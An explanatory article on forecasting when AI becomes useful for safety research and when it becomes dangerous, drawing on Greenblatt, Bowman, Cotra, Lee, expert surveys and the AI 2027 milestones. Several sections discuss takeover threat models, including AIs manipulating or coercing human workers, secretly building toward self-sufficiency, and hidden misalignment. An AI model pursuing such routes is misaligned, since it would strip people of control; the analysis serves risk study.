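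Greenblatt guesses that the risks from a 3x AI are roughly as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His figure is about 5% for a 10x AI and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate AI research fully. He assumes that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. He says the numbers are very uncertain and depend on details of the systems that people will be able to inspect once the systems exist.

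On these figures, the risk grows twentyfold between the first two levels and fivefold between the second and the third, with no obvious point at which AI becomes dangerous. The danger threshold therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable. It falls between 3x and 10x AIs if the limit is 1%, and between 10x AIs and full automation if the limit is 10%. Both thresholds are probably below TED-AI.

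However, the percentages combine AIs' ability to take over with their motive to do so. A 5% risk could mean that half of such AIs would want to take over and a tenth of those would succeed, or that a tenth would want to and half of those would succeed. In the second case, 10x AIs would be well past the danger threshold. Greenblatt doesn't split the numbers, but he expects serious misalignment to become plausible (above 5%) substantially before the overall risk passes about 3%. If he is right, there will be a period when people have good reason to distrust their AIs but the AIs probably can't yet take over. He is less sure of this order if AIs keep reasoning in text that people can follow, because misalignment might then become plausible only at very high capability.

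### Bowman's three chapters

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is an older plan that assumes risk and capability rise together. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic but was giving his own view, not the company's. He divides the work into three chapters according to how capable the company's best models are relative to transformative AI, which could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

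In Chapter 1 the models are below that line and people prepare. Chapter 2, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when the best models start to reach the line but are not dramatically superhuman. AI greatly speeds up both safety and capabilities research, and people can still loosely follow how it succeeds. In Chapter 3 the models are broadly superhuman and may act in ways that people struggle to understand. Bowman thinks that if good enough safeguards exist by then, it will probably be because of a surge of AI-assisted safety research during the Chapter 2 window.

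Bowman matches the chapters to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of how much protection a model needs. In his scheme, the first transformative models pose ASL-4 risks, and the first substantially superhuman ones pose ASL-5 risks. He admits that this match isn't guaranteed, and he takes his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

Greenblatt guessed differently a few months later. He put 10x AIs at late ASL-4 or early ASL-5, although a 10x AI is only as smart as a median engineer and can't replace everyone who works remotely. He put TED-AI at ASL-5 or higher. Some of this difference may be about terminology, since Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above ASL-3. The rest is a disagreement about how dangerous roughly human-level AI would be.

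Greenblatt's later remark about full automation raises a further problem for Bowman's plan. In Chapter 2, AI has not automated AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. But if AI can run AI research by itself before it can do every other remote job, the explosion might start before Chapter 2 is properly under way. Bowman partly allows for this, warning that Chapter 2 could end abruptly and that people should prepare for Chapter 3 earlier than seems natural.

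### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt soon lowered his estimate of the speed-up that comes with a given task length. In 2024 he had paired four-hour tasks with a 3x speed-up for all research labour. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected that by early 2027 AIs would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. He paired this with a speed-up of only about 2x, and only for research engineering.

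In spring 2026 Greenblatt found that a single task length was too crude. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AIs have a time horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. On the easily checked tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the software passes them. Most AI research instead requires expensive experiments, or judgement about which ideas are worth trying and what the results mean. Greenblatt thinks AIs are improving at this judgement much more slowly than at carrying out tasks.

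This helps to explain why competent AIs have sped up research less than his 2024 descriptions would suggest. One commenter on the 2024 post put OpenAI's o3 at about the 60th percentile of Google's junior hires, above his description of a 3x AI. Yet in April 2026 his best guess for Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview was a labour acceleration of about 1.55x. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview later that year, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said that AIs could already match people who are mediocre at machine learning research, but that this level of skill isn't very helpful.

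Greenblatt also tried to automate safety research itself, which bears more directly on the usefulness threshold. He wrote software to coordinate AI agents and gave them small empirical projects. On relatively straightforward projects, the agents completed pieces of work that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. Their poor judgement was again the main obstacle, and he often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly than necessary. He expects that AIs will soon often manage many weeks of well-specified safety research. That would be a real help to a safety team, though people would still have to specify the research.

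The acceleration may have grown quickly since April. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's November report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it set for itself, which is progress at twice the earlier pace. If AI caused the whole doubling, Redwood Research's formula implies a labour acceleration of about 5.3x, which is between Greenblatt's first two levels. With the highest exponent he finds plausible, it is still about 3.7x. But METR's range for the speed-up starts at 1.3x, which would need a labour acceleration of only about 2x, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has reached the 3x level.

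Greenblatt's forecasts use a version of Cotra's parity milestone in which losing the AI means going back to the AI of 2020. This is a lower bar than full automation, at which firing all the human researchers would slow research by only about 5%. He has also called for a stricter definition of TED-AI than the AI Futures Project's, requiring that an employer would choose the AI over the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, excluding physical work.

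His median date for parity is early 2031, and his median for TED-AI is about three and a half years later. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the time between them to be about 1.75 years. These figures differ because each stage has a small chance of taking very long. For example, suppose two stages each independently take one, two or six years, with equal probability. The median for the second stage is two years, but the median for finishing both is seven years, five years after the median for finishing the first.

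The interval is even shorter if it starts at full automation. In the interview, Greenblatt said he expected that AI would probably beat all humans on the job within a year of that point, and his median guess was that AI would make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. He also estimates that the unmitigated risk reaches 25% at full automation. Most of the time for using AI labour while the risk is still modest would therefore have to come before full automation, when AIs speed up research several times over but still need people to choose the experiments.

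## Individual judgement: capability levels defined by what happens without humans

Ajeya Cotra's milestones are based on how much of a field's output would continue if the people left, whereas Greenblatt's levels are based on how much faster people work with AI. Cotra's milestones are a less direct guide to when AI becomes useful, but they bear more directly on danger, because AI systems that seized control might have to manage without willing human help.

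### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) compares how much output a field would lose without its humans with how much it would lose without its AI.

| Stage | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At adequacy, output without humans is just above zero. At parity, removing the AI reduces output by 75 units, while removing the humans reduces it by only 70. At supremacy, removing the humans raises output to 105.

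The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but would fall by 100% without people.

People still contribute a lot at parity, since firing everyone in the example would reduce output by 70%. In January 2026 Cotra had forecast a more demanding milestone, "full automation of AI R&D", at which firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. In the example, output without humans would have to be more than 75 units, compared with 30 at parity. She thinks the two milestones will come at similar times, which is reasonable if AI improves quickly after parity.

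AI can be transformatively useful without reaching any of these milestones. Suppose a safety team gets ten times as much done with AI, but the AI gets hopelessly stuck within weeks if the team leaves. Its output without humans is then roughly zero. Research parity is therefore a late sign that AI has reached the usefulness threshold. Even at parity, safety work may lag, because parity is defined for AI research as a whole.

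In April 2026 Cotra thought AIs had probably not yet reached adequacy at AI research. She expected progress to stop within weeks if AI agents replaced every human researcher and engineer. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to notice when AIs reach this level, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

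### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and AI production, the two fields she expects to set the pace for all the others. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants. Redwood Research reports Cotra's median dates for the two parity milestones. She describes the timing of the research milestones in words. The entries below for production adequacy and supremacy are inferred only from the order of the milestones.

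| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years of April 2026, if not already | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After mid-2032 |

The research milestones come close together because, at parity, AI research would in effect have millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips, from far less data than today's AI needs. Automating production would then mainly require deploying the AI widely and building enough machines for it to control.

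Her medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart. Greenblatt's are nearly four years apart, at early 2031 and late 2034, though the typical interval is shorter than the difference between medians. His second milestone is harder than hers because it adds everything needed to win wars, such as strategy, tactics, logistics and cyberattack, which makes it closer to an estimate of when AI could take over.

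Cotra claims that takeover would be trivial once AI reaches production supremacy. In the Planned Obsolescence post, she argues that people would by then be worse than useless at any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as launching something into space or blowing something up, and that every country would rely entirely on an automated military. She places production supremacy well past the point at which AI could only just survive without people.

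### A self-sufficient AI population

In a January post, *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) offers that earlier point as a more concrete target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence", a term that people understand in very different ways. To count as self-sufficient, the AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them, must be able to multiply indefinitely without people.

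At first the AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. They could make some copies of themselves by using the existing chips more efficiently, but would eventually need more hardware. That would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building new power stations. They would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short, and perhaps prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

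This is a higher bar than production adequacy. Suppose robots working alone could build two new robots a year for every hundred they had, while ten wore out. AI production would be adequate, since output without humans would be above zero, but the robot population would still shrink to zero.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still maintain the power stations, AIs that could do the job may not have enough robots in place to take over when the people disappear. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because companies will compete to automate their own operations.

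AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would lose the workers who keep them running, and would eventually shut down too. AIs must therefore be self-sufficient to cause human extinction and survive it. Extinction could still happen earlier, because an AI might not care about surviving, or might misjudge how much it needed people.

Takeover could also come before AIs are self-sufficient. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra allows that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, possibly in secret, or even keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She says people should not wait for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. The concept of self-sufficiency may still help people spot an early attempt, since an AI trying to take over now would have to take steps towards needing people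 less.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. These estimates are hard to reconcile exactly with her median of mid-2032 for production parity. If AI matters more than people to the whole supply chain by then, a population that can barely sustain itself should be close, but in her debate with Lee she gives it a 50% chance within ten years.

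### Lee's objections

In their debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, says it wouldn't surprise him if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But he puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

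One reason is that robots still lag behind the human body. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee recalls visiting Starship, whose pavement robots deliver lunches, six years before the debate. The robots worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't, even though they needed no major breakthrough. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from one humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones.

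Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that poor brains limit them more than poor bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful. She also asks whether people should extrapolate if production of good robots were clearly doubling every year.

The answer matters less than the number of robots required. If output starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, and no robot breaks, the total passes one million in the seventh year, ten million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. The millions of bodies Cotra mentions would therefore fit her ten-year forecast, but 100 million would not. Breakdowns would make these totals harder to reach. If each robot runs for a week between repairs, a million robots need 52 million repairs a year.

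The existing trend in robot production is weak evidence for either side. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production can easily double fast from a tiny base, and that most buyers want humanoid robots for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. But production is growing faster than it did for many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have so far had little reason to invest in highly automated production lines.

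Lee's second objection is that industry relies heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which workers have learned on the job and nobody has written down. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could recover the rest from textbooks and experiments. Her first point depends on automation happening before the people disappear, which she expects.

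Lee also doubts that the profits are large enough. Replacing its staff would save a chip factory some wages, but might not make it run much faster. Cotra responds that demand for AI chips is outgrowing supply, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories, and automation would help. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that expertise may be harder to supply than routine labour, much of which machines already do.

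Lee's best point about incentives is that a company may have little reason to automate the last 1% of a process. It is often cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay someone to carry parts to it than to build a humanoid that can do both jobs. A self-sufficient AI population, however, would have to do all of the work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the remaining tasks by learning many skills from broad training, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If Lee is right, AI could transform industry and still depend on people at thousands of scattered sites.

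There may also be a route that needs few robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

This reflects a wider disagreement over how much automated thinking speeds up physical technology. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines AI that does all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would then happen in one calendar year. At a rate of ten, 20 years of work on robot hands would take two years, but it would take about ten years if building and testing prototypes kept the rate near two. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect very capable AI soon but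 think it will change the physical world slowly.

### How many people a takeover would need

Both debaters think weaker milestones would come before full self-sufficiency. Cotra proposes one in which AI directs about a thousand unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, while robots do nearly everything else. Lee thinks a society run this way would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, but only with far more workers, perhaps tens of millions, because they would have to be on site. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of work its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. He also doubts that the workers would put up with this arrangement.

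Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to work out the real number and track how it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could support an AI takeover.

If AI has to be physically self-sufficient to be dangerous, there is a wide gap between when it becomes useful for research and when it becomes dangerous. On Cotra's April dates, research parity comes roughly two and a half years before production parity, and useful AI would probably arrive even earlier. On Lee's median for self-sufficiency, the gap could last for decades. Safety researchers could have millions of AI assistants throughout that time.

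However, most of that time would come after AI had surpassed people at research. The systems would become much more intelligent before robots were available, and they would be safe only if they couldn't get people to work for them. That is a strong assumption, because tens of millions of people already do the necessary work for wages, and most might carry on if an AI gained control of the companies and governments that employ them. If persuasion or coercion on that scale is enough, the danger threshold could lie near research parity or below it, leaving a narrow window or none.

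*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes three events with separate dates: the point at which human decisions stop mattering, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. It also reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Robots could hardly replace the human workforce that quickly, so an AI that took over on that schedule would almost certainly still need people for physical work. Keeping people in power stations and chip factories might delay extinction, but it would do much less to prevent such a takeover.

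### Cotra's revisions in August and November

In August, Cotra (2026) revisited her January predictions in *Hurtling through 2026*, scoring ten tasks, two in each of five categories. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, and progress in playing and designing games was a bit ahead. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule. AI had beaten two Pokémon games, but no AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, AI was achieving the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

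She didn't automatically raise her odds for the larger milestones. The Planned Obsolescence (2026) post explains that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts for these milestones were probably somewhat too aggressive. She still thought an intelligence explosion could begin before the end of the year.

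METR's findings at Anthropic changed Cotra's views much more. In November she called them the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years and estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In April she had put research supremacy at around 2031. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise expect a milestone close to research parity in 2027.

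If AI reached research parity in 2027 and production parity in mid-2032, the gap would be about five years. It would probably be shorter, because much better AI would speed up work on robots and factories, though Cotra and Lee disagree about how much. The faster research advances relative to physical production, the longer highly capable AI will depend on human workers, and the more the danger threshold will depend on whether AI can control those workers.

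## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Greenblatt's median date for TED-AI is late 2034, and Cotra now forecasts even faster progress. Both have worked on AI risk for years. Surveys reach a wider range of people, most of whom expect comparable milestones much later, though respondents have often underestimated how much AI would progress in the next year or two.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

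The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports predictions made that April and May by a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and they don't necessarily know much about AI.

"Expert" is a broad category here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round, surveyed 277 experts: 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. If the 2026 round had a similar mix of experts, fewer than a quarter of them were computer scientists.

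The panel's main milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047. These dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. For someone who gave all the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI would be 40% by 2050 and would pass 50% some time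 between 2050 and 2065.

This requires less skill than Greenblatt's TED-AI, which has to beat top experts, yet the panel's date is about 15 years later than his. Part of the difference may arise because panellists were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. If a company kept its best system for its own research, that system might never trigger the milestone. An AI that could run all of the company's research but gave mediocre tax advice would not meet it either. AI could therefore pass both the usefulness threshold and the danger threshold well before the panel's AGI arrives.

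On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but many experts seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

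### Forecasts that events have tested

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%, which gives shorter horizons. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

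The median forecasts for reaching an eight-hour horizon were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These dates now look late as well. If 80% horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since May, the pace METR reported in November, they would have passed eight hours around October 2026 and would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times what the experts expected.

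Experts had similarly underestimated AI progress a few months earlier. In a late-2025 survey round reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

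Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't prove that a forecaster's date for AGI is too late. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts for the year with the actual results. The median forecasts were close on a test of open-ended machine learning problems (1.1 against an actual 1.13, where a human expert scores 1) and on very hard mathematics (40% against 40.7%), but too low on cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

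Respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. Someone can expect very high scores and still doubt that they will translate into useful research. The sample was also far from typical. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%.

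### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much forecast dates can depend on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. The survey ran in October 2023, and about 15% of those contacted took part.

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked 1,714 respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone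 by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. If anything, the automation of every job should come first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found this gap in an earlier survey of 352 researchers, who put the automation of every occupation 122 years away.

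This is probably a *framing effect*, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may have pictured physical work only when asked about "occupations", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Also, only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

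A second framing effect is smaller but still large. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given time, such as 10 or 20 years. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight.

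Greenblatt and Cotra expect only a few years between research parity and the next major milestone. Surveys whose answers move by 17 or 69 years with the wording can't reliably show a gap that small. Taking the two thresholds' dates from different surveys would be especially risky, because definitions vary so much.

| Survey | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
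| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| AI Digest, as described by Epoch AI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

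An earlier survey of machine learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a different standard, beating the *median* paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Organisations can also describe the same result differently. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest milestone seems to include robotics, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as being better than humans at every *cognitive* task. If Lee is right about robots, the two versions could be decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's post defines its milestone one way in the main text and another in a footnote, which requires beating *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Phrases such as "virtually all tasks" are just as ambiguous, since the few tasks an AI can't do might be trivial or might be the ones its research depends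 on.

### Company staff, academics and the public

Answers also depend on who is asked. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports sample sizes of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and says the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

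The staff forecast is close to a forecast about the usefulness threshold, because much of the work at Anthropic is AI research. But it concerns each person's own job, and the 20% that AI still couldn't do might include the judgement that matters most in research. Staff see more of the technology than outsiders, but they chose to join a company whose plans depend on rapid progress.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide among researchers. It is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems,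 and what the dangers were.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons included that it would amplify other risks (18 interviews) and that people and institutions would not keep up (17). Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often because of limited computing power. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in telling which research ideas are good.

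One company researcher expected a 40-hour time horizon after about five more doublings of four months each, or in spring 2027. METR reported horizons of about that length roughly half a year earlier than that.

Twenty people gave clear views on whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, and four expected a public release. If those ten are right, surveys about commercially available AI could miss the arrival of the most important systems.

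The figure of 20 out of 25 is limited evidence about the danger threshold because the interviewers, to avoid leading people, defined the relevant systems broadly as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. That could cover anything from a good coding assistant to a complete replacement for the staff, so participants who called it an urgent risk may have had very different capability levels in mind. The sample was also small and not random. The researchers found ten participants through professional contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, which were even smaller, with eight and five researchers, and dealt mainly with bottlenecks and when AI could do particular research tasks.

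### Questions about danger

Most surveys that ask when AI will reach a milestone don't ask whether AI at that level could cause a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues did ask respondents to assume that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then to say how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 38% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. These answers estimate the risk at one very high capability level, but they can't show whether the danger begins at that level or at a much lower one.

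Wording also affects these answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group about the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked a different group about the chance that people's *inability to control* AI would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. The second probability should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

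The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In such an explosion, AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years. If these estimates are right, people would probably have much longer to work with roughly human-level AI than Greenblatt expects.

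AI Digest came closer to asking about specific dangerous abilities when it surveyed forecasters on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people without specialist training. The rating covers misuse but does not address loss of control.

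A pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest of these surveys to covering both thresholds. It involved eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, and it connected AI matching top human researchers, AI progress becoming three times as fast, and extreme effects on society. The pilot measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Progress would count as three times as fast if, before 2029, effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

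The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, which eliminated most of the disagreement between the two groups.

The two groups remained far apart on the chances of four extreme consequences, including disasters on the scale of COVID and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it did, so some of the difference may again come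 from how they understood the question. With only 18 participants, a few unusual answers could change the medians a lot.

Even this pilot did not ask at what level AI could greatly help with safety, or at what level it could take control. No survey appears to have asked about both thresholds. Such a question would be hard to write because it would have to specify the countermeasures as well as the AI. Field and colleagues' participants ran into a related problem when discussing "red lines", capability limits that should trigger a strong response. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger.

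## Scenario forecasts: the milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain from 2025 onwards, mostly month by month. Unlike a survey question, a story this detailed has to cover how well the company guards its AI. It also has to specify what each system can do, what its goals are and who monitors it. In doing so, it places both thresholds, although it uses neither term.

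Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first scenario they completed ended in disaster, so they added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They were aiming for accuracy and recommend neither ending.

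When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means there is about a one in five chance that things go at least this quickly.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

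Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four milestones and estimate how long AI would take to get from each to the next.

A *superhuman coder* can do all the coding in AI research. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. People may still have to choose the experiments. A *superhuman AI researcher* can also choose experiments as well as the best human can, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.

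A *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, this AI's work would be worth nine times the best researcher's. *ASI* passes a similar test in every cognitive field, compared with everyone in the profession.

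The speed-ups below apply to algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same computing power. They compare progress with AI help to progress without it.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time to the next milestone without AI help | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years (15% chance of no gap) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
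| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000x | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Four years of human research would take almost ten months at a 5x speed-up and about two months at 25x. The speed-up grows during that period, so the simulation gives roughly four months. The forecast is very uncertain. Even with the superhuman coder's date taken as given, the 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

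The figure of 19 years comes from a short calculation. Suppose that ten years of research produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more produce a superhuman AI researcher. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so total research must grow by that factor twice more:

$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19 \text{ years}.$$

If the five years were ten, the same reasoning would give $20 \times 2^2 - 20 = 60$ years, more than triple the earlier answer.

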